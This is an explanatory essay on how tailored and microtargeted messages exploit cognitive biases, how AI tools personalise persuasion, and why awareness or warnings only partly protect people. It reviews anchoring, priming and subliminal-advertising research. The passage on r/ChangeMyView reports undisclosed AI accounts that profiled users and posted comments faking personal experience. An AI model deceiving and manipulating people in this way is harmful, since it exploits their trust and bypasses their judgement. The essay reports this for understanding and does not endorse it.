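# How tailored messages exploit cognitive biases, and why awareness protects only in part

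## Biases, tailored messages and kinds of awareness

A tailored message is one that a sender has selected or written to fit what they know or guess about the recipient. Shops, lenders, charities, political campaigns and fraudsters all send them, and in advertising and politics the practice is called microtargeting. Many of these messages work partly by exploiting cognitive biases, the systematic and predictable ways in which people's judgement departs from what the evidence or their own goals would support. Psychologists have spent decades testing the common assumption that people are safe from a bias if they know about it or can see that a message plays on it. The results depend a good deal on what the person knows.

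### The biases persuaders use most

Much of the modern research goes back to *Judgment under Uncertainty*, in which Tversky and Kahneman (1974) described three mental shortcuts that people use to estimate quantities and probabilities. They wrote that the shortcuts usually work but lead to "systematic and predictable errors". Because the errors are predictable, a persuader can plan a message around them.

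Anchoring is the influence of the first number a person sees on their later judgments. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number that came up, and then asked for an estimate. The group that got 10 gave a median estimate of 25, and the group that got 65 gave a median of 45. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect. A shop that prints a high "was" price beside the current one relies on the same effect.

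Loss aversion is the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, pooled 607 estimates from 150 articles and found an average ratio of 1.955, so losing £10 hurts roughly as much as gaining £20 pleases. People differ widely around that average. In surveys of representative samples of Americans, with real money at stake, about half were willing to take gambles that lose money on average. This variation is one reason a sender might want to know who is reading. People also tend to value a thing more because it seems to be running out, a bias known as scarcity. *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (2025) traces scarcity to loss aversion and gives "only a few left" as a typical cue.

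Social proof is the tendency to value something more because other people seem to value it, which is why sellers print testimonials. Authority is the tendency to defer to experts, or to things that look like expertise. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026), which tested marketing copy on language models (the software behind chatbots) rather than on people, includes an example of an authority cue, an invented product with an invented "peer-reviewed trial, n=120, p<0.01". Other buyers and real experts are often worth listening to, but the bias is to give such cues weight whether or not any evidence supports them.

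The default effect is the tendency to stay with an option that someone else has preselected. *The joint effect of framing and defaults on choice behavior* gives the two standard examples. More people are organ donors where the law presumes consent and they must opt out, and more employees save for retirement when their employer enrols them automatically. Defaults are one kind of nudge, a small change in how a choice is presented. Journals publish striking results more readily than null ones. After correcting a large pooled analysis of nudges for this bias, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) found no remaining evidence that nudges work in general, as they report in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*. An average across very different nudges doesn't show how strong any particular default is, but it is a good reason to distrust the larger claims.

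Confirmation bias leads people to look for, favour and remember information that fits what they already believe, so they scrutinise a message less when it opens by agreeing with them. People also rate a claim as truer when they have met it before, an effect known as illusory truth. The usual explanation is that a familiar sentence is easier to process and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants and found a small effect that remained after correction for publication bias. According to earlier work they review, the effect persists even when people can earn money for accuracy or already know the relevant facts.

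Exploiting cognitive biases doesn't require tailoring. Mathur, Acar and colleagues (2019), in *Dark Patterns at Scale*, used an automated browser to search about 11,000 shopping websites for dark patterns, which are designs that steer users against their own interest. They found 1,818 on about 11% of the sites. They counted only patterns visible in text, so the true figure was higher. Each of those sites could show every visitor the same countdown clock. Tailoring adds a guess about which visitors will respond to it.

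### How tailoring works

The process has five steps: collecting data, inferring something about the person, choosing or writing the message, delivering it, and learning from the response.

The data used to tailor a message can range from an age and a postcode to years of browsing. In Scientific American's *Psychological Weapons of Mass Persuasion*, the psychologist Sander van der Linden describes a study of 58,000 volunteers in which a model predicted gender, political affiliation and sexual orientation with impressive accuracy from their Facebook likes, about 170 per person. When messages are tailored to inferred personality, emotions or motives, researchers call this psychological targeting. For example, *Boosting people's ability to detect microtargeted advertising* (Lorenz-Spreen, Geers and colleagues, 2021) used beauty advertisements in two versions, with slogans like "Love the spotlight"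 for extraverts and "Beauty isn't always about being on show" for introverts.

Delivery involves choosing a channel and a time, and learning involves using each click or purchase to decide which version to send next. Van der Linden reports that analytics companies test thirty to forty thousand messages a day in this way. *LLM-Based Intelligent Notification Composition* (2026) describes a shopping system that chose among appeals to urgency, value, social proof and novelty according to the customer's segment and past responses. Click-through rose by 12.5%, mostly among customers who had ignored the standard notifications.

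When people had to write every version of a message, a campaign could afford only a limited number, and software chose among them. A generative AI model can write a new message for each recipient at very little cost, then answer the recipient's objections. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested three ways of tailoring a chatbot's replies to each participant. The simplest put the participant's details into the model's instructions. The second trained the model on conversations, about half of which included personal information such as age, party and the participant's own reasons for an opinion. The third used a separate scoring model, trained on similar material, to pick the most persuasive of several possible replies. Whether such tailoring makes a message much more persuasive than a good untailored one is disputed.

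Between November 2024 and March 2025, a University of Zurich team carried out this whole process with undisclosed AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analyses the 1,532 comments that later came to light. For the personalised comments, a model guessed the user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from past posts. For each post, the system drafted sixteen replies, another model ranked them in a tournament, and the system posted the winner after a random delay. Some comments came from a model the team had trained on earlier replies that users had awarded a "delta", the forum's mark for a changed mind. About 75% of the comments appealed to outside sources and about 65% to personal experience, which the accounts could not have had. These counts don't measure whether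 the appeals changed anyone's mind.

An invented example shows where the biases enter. Marta needs £2,000 to repair the van she works from. A comparison site records that she looked at loans three times between midnight and 2 a.m., and a data broker adds that she missed a card payment in March. A lender's model uses these records to place her in a group classed as short of money, anxious and likely to accept quickly. The model has no direct data on her feelings and relies only on the fact that people with similar records have tended to say yes.

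The message opens with a line about banks letting hard-working people down, which matches a complaint Marta once posted in a traders' forum (confirmation bias). It goes on: "Others pay £90 a week. You pay £59." Beside £90, £59 looks cheap (anchoring), and she does not work out that 52 payments would come to £3,068 for a £2,000 loan. "Don't lose the van" plays on loss aversion, and a twenty-minute countdown plays on scarcity. The message also includes a line about the 4,300 tradespeople who signed up this month (social proof) and a badge from "debt specialists" (authority). On the application form, the box for payment insurance at £4 a week is already ticked (default effect), which adds £208 over the year.

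The advertisement reaches her phone at half past midnight, and over the next four days the £59 figure reappears in her inbox and video feed until repetition makes it seem like the going rate. She opens the message twice but does not apply. The system logs this and sends a version with a shorter countdown, because that has worked on people with similar records. This can happen without anyone at the lender deciding to exploit an anxious woman, or even knowing that the system does so.

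### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion is any attempt to change someone's beliefs or choices. Manipulation is persuasion that works by hiding its aim or bypassing the person's judgement. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, contrasts it with rational persuasion, which has open goals and succeeds only if the evidence survives the person's scrutiny. The study counts exploiting biases as one way of avoiding that scrutiny. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly distinguishes influence without the person's full awareness or understanding from honest argument that leads to a belief the person authentically endorses.

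By this standard, Marta's advertisement mixes persuasion and manipulation. An accurate interest rate would be persuasion, and a countdown that restarts when she reloads the page would be manipulation. The opening sentence about banks is harder to classify. Philosophers disagree about where manipulation begins because no single test catches all the clear cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) explains that defining manipulation as hidden influence leaves out nagging and guilt trips, which are hard not to notice, while defining it as any non-rational influence would count graphic health warnings and dressing up for a job interview as manipulation. Laws set their own limits, usually based on harm.

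The dispute affects how to read experiments, because most of them record whether a message changed people's minds, and that change looks the same on a questionnaire whether a good argument or a trick produced it. Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy" for this reason.

### Four kinds of awareness

"Being aware" of an influence can mean four things, and a person may have one without the others.

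Awareness of presence is knowing that someone is trying to influence you. Marta has it if the loan offer looks like an advertisement, but not if it arrives as a friendly reply in the traders' forum. Awareness of intent is knowing what the sender wants you to believe or do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry separates the two when it contrasts theories on which the influence itself is hidden with theories on which only its aim is hidden. A customer may know that a salesman is trying to influence her and still take him for an adviser with no stake in the outcome.

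Awareness of the tactic means knowing how the message is supposed to work. Mathur and colleagues describe a "limited-time" discount that starts again whenever the shopper refreshes the page. The shopper sees the offer and knows that the shop wants a sale, but does not know that the deadline is false. They also describe the decoy, an option that a seller includes only to make another one look better. Shoppers can inspect every option and still miss what the decoy is for.

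Awareness of the size of the effect is knowing how far the message has moved you. This is probably the hardest of the four, since you have to know what you would have thought without the message. In the wheel of fortune experiment, the subjects watched the number come off the wheel and had every reason to think it irrelevant, but their estimates still moved toward it. Tversky and Kahneman also remarked, from observation rather than experiment, that psychologists who conduct selection interviews often feel considerable confidence in their predictions even when they know the research showing that such interviews are highly fallible.

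### How researchers measure an effect

Nobody can observe the same person both with and without a message, so experimenters randomly assign people to groups and compare the groups' averages. They often measure agreement on a 0–100 scale. Akbulut and colleagues had participants rate a belief on such a scale, either talk to a chatbot or read information cards, and then rate the belief again. If agreement ends up averaging 55 in one group and 50 in the other, the effect is five points.

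Points also describe shares of people or answers, and there it matters whether a figure is absolute or relative. In one experiment by Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues, participants who had received feedback on their own personality correctly judged 90% of the time whether an advertisement targeted them, against 64% for a control group. That is a gain of 26 percentage points, or about 41% in relative terms. The two figures differ much more when events are rare. Scientific American reports that personality-matched advertisements brought 40% more clicks. If 10 people in 10,000 click on an ordinary advertisement, a 40% increase brings that to 14, a gain of 0.04 percentage points.

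Researchers usually compare results from different scales by expressing them in standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers spread around their average. The effect size *d* is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, and *g* adds a correction for small samples. Ye and colleagues put the illusory truth effect at *g* = 0.37, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values compatible with the data) from 0.30 to 0.44. On a 0–100 scale with a standard deviation of 25, that would be about nine points. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of a repeated claim will be higher than a randomly chosen rating of a new one about 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect.

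Other studies report a correlation, *r*, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two things vary together. For two groups of equal size, *d* = 2*r*/√(1 − *r*²). *What Stimuli Are Necessary for Anchoring Effects to Occur?*, a study from Japan, takes *r* = 0.30 as the smallest anchoring effect in an earlier meta-analysis and converts it to *d* = 0.629, so a correlation that looks modest can correspond to a fairly large difference between groups. For comparison, *Publication bias in psychology* classes 0.12 as a small effect, 0.33 as medium and 0.86 as large, based on experiments that researchers have replicated several times.

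Whether a small effect matters depends on how many people receive the message and how close the outcome is. Van der Linden cites an experiment on 61 million Facebook users in which messages urging people to vote had an effect of around 0.39%, which he estimates produced 282,000 extra votes.

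## Theory: what a person must do to undo an influence

The average effect of a message combines the responses of people who went along with it and people who recognised the attempt to persuade them and resisted. Theories about recognising persuasion give good reasons to expect awareness to help, but theories about what people must do after a message has influenced them give reasons to expect it to fall short.

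### How awareness could protect people

Persuasion knowledge is what a person believes about persuaders' motives and tactics and uses to cope with them. Friestad and Wright (1994) proposed the idea in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* because theories of persuasion had ignored it. In their model, a customer has her own goals and studies the seller while the seller studies her.

Chen Xing's *Notes on Friestad & Wright (1994)* describes three kinds of belief a person can draw on, which concern tactics, the seller and the product. A car buyer may know that "another customer is interested" is a standard line, that the dealer wants the largest profit on each sale, and roughly what such a car costs. If she knows little about cars, she relies more on what she knows about selling.

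The important part of the model for awareness is the "change-of-meaning principle". When a salesman offers to check with his manager, he seems at first to be doing the buyer a favour. Once she recognises the line as a tactic, she responds to it differently. This kind of awareness works before the tactic has had its effect, so the buyer has no mistaken judgement to repair.

This only helps if she thinks of it at the time. Campbell and Kirmani (2000), in *Consumers' Use of Persuasion Knowledge*, proposed that customers use their persuasion knowledge when they infer that a salesperson may have a motive for persuading them. They proposed that this depends on how readily such motives come to mind and how much attention the customer can spare. A shopper with two tired children may not think of the tricks she knows. But according to *Lay Theories of Manipulation*, which draws on three studies, consumers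 with a strong need to make sense of events detect persuasion both where it exists and where it does not.

Recognising persuasion does not always lead to distrust. *Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace* (2021), a meta-analysis, notes that most studies find more coping and less favourable evaluations of the seller, but that the findings vary considerably. The four studies in *Beyond Skepticism* found that recognising persuasion can make a seller more credible.

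Reactance, the resistance people feel when they think their freedom to choose is under threat, requires much less knowledge. Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and Forearmed?*, trace the idea to Brehm (1966). A person who hears "This message is designed to induce you to change your attitudes" may reject the message before learning what it is about. Reactance is therefore quick, but because it responds to pressure, it doesn't help people tell a dishonest loan offer from sound medical advice.

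Counterarguing means producing objections to a message while or after receiving it. Wood and Quinn, who pooled the experiments on warnings in two meta-analyses, describe how a warning can start this process before the message arrives. People who expect a challenge on a topic that matters to them think of arguments against it and of support for their own view. To do this, they need time, attention and some idea of the position they will have to argue against. Because they are defending an opinion rather than checking whether it is true, a participant who ends up less persuaded after a warning has resisted the message but has not necessarily judged it better.

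A warning can even push people towards the message. McGuire and Millman suggested in 1965 that some people who expect a strong appeal shift towards it in advance, so that they won't feel gullible when it persuades them. Cialdini and colleagues thought people were moving to the middle of the scale to look open-minded. Either way the shift seems shallow, because attitudes in Cialdini's experiments went back to where they started when the experimenters cancelled the appeal.

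### Four conditions for correcting a judgement

An influence is harder to resist once it is part of what a person thinks. In 1994 Wilson and Brekke named this problem mental contamination, meaning an unwanted judgement, feeling or action that results from mental processing the person is unaware of or cannot control. *Mental Contamination and the Debiasing Problem* (Wilson, Centerbar and Brekke, 2002) gives the example of Ms. Green, a law firm partner who interviews a young African-American lawyer, finds him arrogant and argues against hiring him. Afterwards she wonders whether his race affected her impression. She cannot tell by introspection, because she is aware of the impression but not of how she formed it.

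*A New Look at Anchoring Effects* (Wilson, Houston and colleagues, 1996) restates the conditions for avoiding contamination. People must be aware that a bias has occurred, want to correct it, know its direction and size, and have enough control over their responses to correct it. If any of these conditions is not met, the correction fails.

People can miss an influence simply because it doesn't look like one. Wilson, Houston and colleagues ask the reader to imagine writing down a friend's street address, 3459, and then estimating how many physicians practise in the area. Few people would think to ask whether the address had affected their estimate. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued from a review of experiments that people can be unaware of what influenced them, unaware that their response has changed, or aware of both but not that one caused the other.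 Marta, the van owner in the earlier example, has read the £90 figure and thinks £59 is cheap, but she may not connect the two. Someone who is sure that advertising doesn't work on them has even less reason to look for a connection.

People may not want to correct for a bias if they like the conclusion it leads to or feel entitled to that conclusion. For *Flexible Correction Processes in Social Judgment* (1998), Petty, Wegener and White asked Ohio State University students to judge a proposal without letting their feelings about the speaker, who had links to the rival University of Michigan, interfere. Midway through the study, Michigan's football team beat a previously undefeated Ohio State, and the researchers analysed the later sessions separately. Students in those sessions reported making much less effort to set their feelings aside (4.9 on an 11-point scale, against 7.5 before the match),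 and the instruction to do so had no effect on them. They knew what might bias them but apparently saw no reason to correct for it.

Knowing the direction and size of an influence is harder still. Wilson, Houston and colleagues argue that even people who knew that Tversky and Kahneman's wheel of fortune had influenced their estimate would not know how much to adjust it. Already knowing the subject is one way round this problem. Wilson, Houston and colleagues found that knowledgeable people were less susceptible to arbitrary numbers. The researchers had predicted this because such people can retrieve an answer directly from memory. If Marta knew the usual price of a £2,000 loan, she wouldn't need to estimate how far the £90 had moved her.

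The last condition, being able to adjust, depends partly on effort. Wilson and Brekke drew on the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, in a passage reprinted in Bet On It's *Bias, Assent, and the Psychological Plausibility of Rational Irrationality*. On an account that goes back to Descartes, people first understand a claim and then decide whether to accept it. Gilbert preferred Spinoza's account, in which people accept a claim in the act of understanding it and may then "unbelieve" it. An alert reader usually reaches the same conclusion on either account. A tired or busy reader never gets to the second step, which on Spinoza's account leaves her believing the claim. Gilbert's experiments supported Spinoza, since people whose attention he had taxed found it difficult to reject false statements.

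Trying hard to avoid an error can also backfire under strain. Wegner (2009), writing on mental control, argues that people watch for the error they want to avoid, and that under stress, time pressure or distraction, watching for it makes it more likely.

The timing of a warning also matters. *Non-Conscious Influences on Consumer Choice* (Fitzsimons et al., 2002) describes research by Menon and Raghubir on people who judge something by how easily examples come to mind. People relied less on this ease when the researchers discredited it as a cue, but it kept affecting their judgements if they had already experienced it by then. A notice about false countdowns may therefore help Marta less once she has felt rushed.

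By then she may also have forgotten where a thought came from. Marks and Arkes (2010), in *The effects of mental contamination on the hindsight bias*, concluded from eight experiments that people's success in disregarding information depends on source confusion, or mixing up where they learned it. She cannot easily discard the lender's figure if she remembers it as something she already knew.

### Correcting by one's own theory of the bias

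Wilson and Brekke's review of experiments on awareness, quoted at length in Econlib's *Overcoming Bias* (2010), describes confusing results. In some studies awareness removed the influence, while in others people adjusted too little, too much, or not at all. The review's main example of adjusting too much is priming, in which an experimenter brings an idea to mind before asking for a judgement. People who have just been thinking about kindness usually rate a stranger as kinder than they otherwise would, but those who realise that kindness is on their minds for an arbitrary reason often rate the stranger as less kind than they would have without the priming.

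The flexible correction model, which Wegener and Petty developed in the 1990s, accounts for this spread of results. As Petty and colleagues summarise it, people look for and find a possible source of bias, form or recall a theory about its direction and strength, and then adjust their judgement by that theory. The adjustment depends on the bias they believe in, not the actual one. People who think a friendly speaker makes a proposal look better will judge the proposal less favourably to compensate, while those who think the opposite will judge it more favourably. They overcorrect if their theory exaggerates the bias, and they introduce a bias if there was none to correct.

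Petty and colleagues tested this in two experiments. In the first, 120 Ohio State students read a speech in favour of compulsory final-year exams, from a speaker who had either praised or insulted the university's students in an interview. Half of them then read an instruction not to let their opinion of the speaker influence them. Without the instruction, students favoured the exams more when the speaker was likeable (0.18 against −0.35, in standardised units). With it, they favoured the exams slightly more when the speaker was dislikeable (0.23 against −0.07), mostly because support was higher among students who read the dislikeable speaker's speech. Strong arguments were more persuasive than weak ones by the same margin whether or not students had seen the instruction. Correcting for a bias and examining the arguments therefore seem to be separate activities, and a person can do one without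 the other.

The second experiment, with 56 students, added a group encouraged to think hard. These students read that the exams might begin the following year and had to remember only one digit during the task, while the others read that the exams were ten years off and had to remember seven digits. Among the students who were thinking hard and had no instruction to correct, the speaker's manner made almost no difference (8.43 for the disliked speaker and 9.00 for the liked one, on a scale from −16 to 16), so they had nothing to correct. Students in this position who were told to correct did so anyway, and the disliked speaker became more persuasive than the liked one. Each group had only about seven students, so the effect sizes are rough, but the model predicts this reversal and the simple view that awareness protects people does not.

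### A worked example

A message can keep most of its effect even when each step in correcting for it looks fairly successful. Suppose, using invented figures, that a message moves people by an average of 10 points on a 0–100 scale. Of its readers, 40% notice the influence, and 75% of those care enough to correct for it. Those who try remove half of it, because they underestimate its size or run out of attention. The average effect then falls by 0.40 × 0.75 × 0.50 = 0.15, or 15%, which leaves 8.5 points.

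Now suppose that a notice tells everyone about the influence.

| Invented case | Notice | Of those, try to correct | Share of effect they remove | Average effect left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No notice | 40% | 75% | 50% | 8.5 points |
| Everyone told | 100% | 75% | 50% | 6.25 points |
| Everyone told, but the newly told care less | 100% | 60% | 50% | 7 points |
| Everyone told, with the size of the effect | 100% | 75% | 90% | 3.25 points |
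| Everyone told, with an exaggerated size | 100% | 75% | 150% | −1.25 points |

Telling everyone about the influence raises the reduction in its effect from 15% to 37.5%, which still leaves 62.5% of the effect. In the third row, the notice achieves less because only half of the newly told people care, since people who notice an influence unprompted are probably also the ones who mind it most. Once everyone knows, the remaining obstacle is mostly getting the size of the correction right, and a notice alone doesn't help with that.

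The average in the last row also makes the notice look more effective than it was. It is close to zero, but a quarter of the readers are still 10 points too high and the rest are 5 points too low.

The multiplication assumes that people who notice the influence are as susceptible to it as everyone else. If the message moves the 40% who notice by only 4 points and the other 60% by 14, the average shift is still 10 points, but self-correction now removes only 6% of it. A sender who tailors messages has reason to produce this pattern. Marta's advertisement reached her after midnight, when she had little attention to spare, and it opened with an opinion she already held, so she had little wish to argue with it. Even a system optimized only for clicks will tend to find readers and moments for which one of the conditions fails.

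### What the theories predict about warnings

The four conditions rest on a two-process view of judgement, in which a fast, automatic response comes first and slower thinking may or may not revise it. The best-known version for persuasion is the elaboration likelihood model. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) describe its two routes in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*. People who think hard about a message weigh its arguments and raise objections, and any change of mind tends to be larger and last longer. People who give it passing attention rely on cues, such as how likeable the speaker seems.

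On the two-process view, a warning works only if it makes the slower process start and finish. Warnings should therefore help more when they arrive before the message, when the reader has time, and when they explain the tactic and how strongly it works. They should help little against effects such as anchoring, where the reader cannot trace the influence. Wilson, Houston and colleagues hypothesized that anchoring would be very hard to avoid even for people who had been warned about it and wanted to avoid it. The two-process view also predicts that some warnings will make readers overcorrect.

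The rival view is that persuasion works mostly by giving people reasons and information. Argyle and colleagues associate it with the political scientist Alexander Coppock, whose research suggests that compelling political information generally persuades people by small but consistent and durable amounts, as long as the message doesn't strongly signal which group the sender belongs to. If that is right, most persuaded people have nothing to undo. A warning that someone is trying to persuade them just adds the fact that the source has an interest. A sensible reader will discount claims that rest on the sender's word, but not arguments she can check herself. General warnings should therefore have small effects, while specific ones ("this deadline resets when you refresh the page") should have large effects because they remove a reason the reader was relying on. Knowing the subject should also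 protect people better than knowing psychology.

Argyle and colleagues' own experiments fit neither view neatly. In two studies, with 1,862 and 1,819 participants, they had the language model GPT-4 try to change Americans' opinions on immigration and schools. Six-turn conversations designed to make people think harder did not clearly persuade more than a single generic message, which is a problem for the idea that extra thought makes persuasion stronger. In one kind of conversation, the model offered no arguments or new information and only drew out participants' own thoughts. This moved opinions about as much as the conversations with arguments did, which the information view does not easily explain.

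Each view may be right about a different kind of message. The number on a wheel of fortune carries no information about Africa, while a case for changing immigration policy consists largely of reasons. The two views' predictions differ most clearly for distracted readers. If people resist by correcting an automatic response, distracting them after a warning should restore most of the message's effect. The warning should still work on distracted readers if they resist by discounting a source they have learned to distrust, provided they took the warning in.

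## Laboratory studies of influence below awareness

People who talk about "subconscious" influence often treat three different claims as one, though evidence for one is not evidence for the others. A person may be unaware of the stimulus, as Marta would be if the lender flashed its name during a video for a fiftieth of a second, too briefly for her to see. She may see the stimulus but be unaware of its effect on her, as Marta is when she reads £90 and then finds £59 cheap. Or she may be unaware of her own attitude, and hold a liking that she would not report if asked. This may be true of Marta if she says that she distrusts lenders but warms to this one's logo whenever it appears.

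### Messages nobody sees

The fear of subliminal messages, which are too brief or faint to notice consciously, dates largely from a press conference. According to Scientific American's *How Advertisements Manipulate Behavior*, the market researcher James Vicary announced on 12 September 1957 that he had flashed "Eat popcorn" and "Drink Coca-Cola" onto a cinema screen in Fort Lee, New Jersey, every five seconds during the film *Picnic*. He claimed that over six weeks popcorn sales had risen by almost 58% and Coke sales by 18%.

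Vicary never published the study. Pratkanis (1992), in *The Cargo Cult Science of Subliminal Persuasion*, describes what happened when others asked for proof. A controlled test supervised by an independent firm found no change in purchases. In 1958 Canada's public broadcaster flashed "Phone Now" 352 times during a popular television show, and nobody called. When it asked viewers to guess the message, almost 500 wrote in. None guessed correctly, but almost half said they had felt hungry or thirsty during the show, presumably because they had heard the cinema story. In 1962 Vicary admitted that he had done no research beyond what he needed for a patent and had "a small amount of data-too small to be meaningful". By then, Britain and Australia had banned subliminal advertising.

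Pratkanis and colleagues later tested audio tapes sold as containing hidden messages that improve memory or self-esteem. Volunteers listened every day for five weeks, half of them to a mislabeled tape. The tapes changed neither memory nor self-esteem on the researchers' tests, but the volunteers tended to believe they had improved in whatever the label promised. People can therefore feel a hidden influence that isn't there, as well as miss one that is.

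People can respond to things they say they did not see. Vokey, in *Subliminal Messages*, distinguishes two thresholds. Below the subjective threshold, people say they are only guessing. Below the lower, objective threshold, their guesses are no better than chance. Between the two, people who insist they saw nothing still guess correctly more often than chance would predict. Vokey finds no compelling evidence that anything below the objective threshold affects people, and puts Vicary's flashes, supposedly a third of a millisecond long, well below it.

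Words that people cannot report seeing can also speed up or slow down a response that follows immediately. Van den Bussche, Van den Noortgate and Reynvoet, in *Mechanisms of Masked Priming*, pooled experiments in which a second image covers, or masks, a briefly shown word, and found a reliable effect. But recognising "dog" slightly faster after an unseen "cat" is very different from being influenced to buy a drink.

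Karremans, Stroebe and Claus (2006), in *Beyond Vicary's fantasies*, tested whether flashing a brand name below awareness could influence which drink people chose. While participants worked on a task that involved spotting items on a screen, the researchers flashed "Lipton Ice" at them 25 times. For a control group, they flashed "Npeic Tol", a meaningless string made from the same letters. Participants then chose between Lipton Ice and Spa Rood, a common mineral water. Those exposed to the brand name chose it more often, but only if they were thirsty. In a second experiment, the researchers made some participants thirsty by giving them something salty, and found the same pattern. The proposed explanation is that a thirsty person is already looking for a drink, and the flash makes one brand come to mind more easily.

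Later tests have cast doubt on even this modest effect. Smarandescu and Shimp (2015), in *Drink coca-cola, eat popcorn, and choose powerade*, found it twice in thirsty people, once in a simulated shop. It disappeared when they put 15 minutes between the flash and the choice, and an advertiser would usually need it to last at least that long. Huestegge, in *Effects of subliminal brand priming on subsequent consumer choice?*, saw some hints of an effect in a first experiment with 230 participants, but found none in a second with 146 people, all made as thirsty as possible. According to *Who does Red Bull give wings to?*, earlier meta-analytic work estimated the effect of subliminal persuasion at about *r* = 0.06, equivalent to *d* = 0.12.

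The case for taking subliminal influence seriously rests on masked-word experiments. A 1999 reply to Pratkanis in Skeptical Inquirer argued on general grounds that subliminal persuasion might be less far-fetched than sceptics supposed. That may be so, but later studies have found at best a small effect that lasts a few minutes in people who already want what the message offers.

### Can a warning protect people from something they cannot see?

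Verwijmeren, Karremans and colleagues (2013), in *Warning*, asked whether people could shield themselves from a subliminal advertisement. Jarrett (2013) describes the first study in *Given a warning, we can shield ourselves from subliminal messages*. Some of the 173 students saw the name of a drink, 7-Up or Nestea, for 17 milliseconds, and a control group saw no brand. The researchers told half of those exposed to a brand that they would see a subliminal message and that such messages can affect behaviour. All the students then made a hypothetical choice between the two drinks. Thirsty students who had not been warned tended to choose the brand they had been shown, but those who had been warned did not.

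The researchers also gave the students a number to remember, short for some and long for others. If people resist by effortful correction, those with the long number should have resisted less successfully, but the length made no difference. In a second study, a warning given after the flashes worked as well as one given before them, although theories of correction predict that an early warning should help more.

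These students could not have adjusted against a known bias, as Petty and colleagues' students did, because they did not know which brand they had been shown. Verwijmeren and colleagues suggest that the warning made people more cautious about relying on whichever drink came to mind first. A person can be cautious in this way without knowing where the thought came from or how strong the influence was.

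How much weight this result deserves depends on the effect the warning is supposed to remove. With 173 students divided among three groups, and an effect expected only in the thirsty ones, the main comparison probably rested on a few dozen people. Two of the researchers had also worked on the 2006 study, so the experiment was not an independent replication of it. And as Jarrett notes, the connection between the warning and the choice was obvious in the laboratory. People who are told that a drinks experiment contains hidden messages, and are then asked to pick a drink, have a strong hint about what to guard against, which a viewer in a supermarket a day later does not have.

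### Visible cues and behavioural priming

Most research on unconscious influence uses stimuli that people can see. Behavioural priming is meant to change what people do as well as how they judge. In the best-known experiment, by Bargh, Chen and Burrows (1996), participants rearranged scrambled words into sentences, and those whose words related to old age afterwards walked more slowly. In another well-known experiment, people primed with the word "professor" scored 13 percent better on a trivia test than people primed with "soccer hooligans". The participants read the words, so the claim is that they were unaware of the words' effect on them. If it were true, a sender could steer behaviour with a few words that nobody would think to resist.

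Other laboratories had trouble reproducing these results. Scientific American's *Disputed Results a Fresh Blow for Social Psychology* reports nine experiments, by David Shanks and colleagues, that failed to reproduce the professor effect. For the walking study, Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026) counts 12 studies with 15 tests as of 2012. Their results varied so much that a new study could have been expected to find anything from *d* = −0.1 to *d* = 1.0. Researchers who did not get Bargh's result had often published theirs as a discovery about when priming works, so their studies did not look like failed replications.

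Two large reviews of the field reach opposite conclusions. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Priming Behavior*, pooled 351 studies and found an average effect of *d* = 0.37, about the same for subliminal primes (0.41) as for visible ones (0.36). Most of their corrections for publication bias left a smaller but real effect, though a correction that assumed severe bias in favour of positive results reduced it to 0.03. Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies*, collected 70 close replications of published experiments, 94% of which produced a smaller effect than the original.

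| Set of results | Number | Average *d* | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dai and colleagues: not preregistered | 843 | 0.37 | 0.34 to 0.41 |
| Dai and colleagues: preregistered | 13 | 0.02 | −0.20 to 0.24 |
| Mac Giolla and colleagues: replications with an original author on the team | 18 | 0.40 | 0.23 to 0.58 |
| Mac Giolla and colleagues: replications by independent teams | 52 | 0.002 | −0.03 to 0.03 |

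Preregistration means that researchers publish their plan before collecting data, so they can't choose the analysis that gives the best result. None of the 52 independent replications found a significant effect in the original direction, while 12 of the 18 that involved an original author did.

Dai and colleagues, who defend priming, argue that 13 preregistered effects are too few to settle anything, that replicators also make choices that can hide an effect, and that they may find failures easier to publish than successes. Others argue that priming depends on details of the setting that only the original researchers know how to reproduce. Mac Giolla and colleagues respond that if nobody can specify those details and test them, other people have little reason to believe the finding. That reply is enough for a question about persuasion, because an influence that only its discoverers can produce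 would be of little use to an advertiser, who cannot control where, when or in what mood people see an ad.

Replication Index's *Priming* (2026) attributes the gap to researchers running many small studies, analysing them flexibly and publishing the successes. Pooling any number of such studies reproduces their distortions. I would not conclude from this that no cue of this kind ever changes behaviour, but the dramatic claims have lost most of their support.

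### Liking by association

Evaluative conditioning is a change in how much someone likes a thing because of what it appeared with. Advertisers rely on it when they put a car beside a beautiful coastline. The effect is well established. A meta-analysis by Hofmann and colleagues (2010) found an average effect of *d* = 0.52, with larger effects among people who were aware of the pairings.

Researchers dispute whether evaluative conditioning, in which people come to like or dislike something because of what it appears with, also works on people who never notice the pairings. The leading evidence that it does came from the surveillance task, which Olson and Fazio introduced in 2001. Participants play the role of security guards, watching a stream of pictures and words and pressing a key when a particular target appears. Among the other items, one unfamiliar cartoon character repeatedly appears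 with pleasant words and images and another with unpleasant ones. Afterwards participants say which character they prefer. In the original study, people who seemed not to have noticed the pairings still preferred the character that had appeared with pleasant items.

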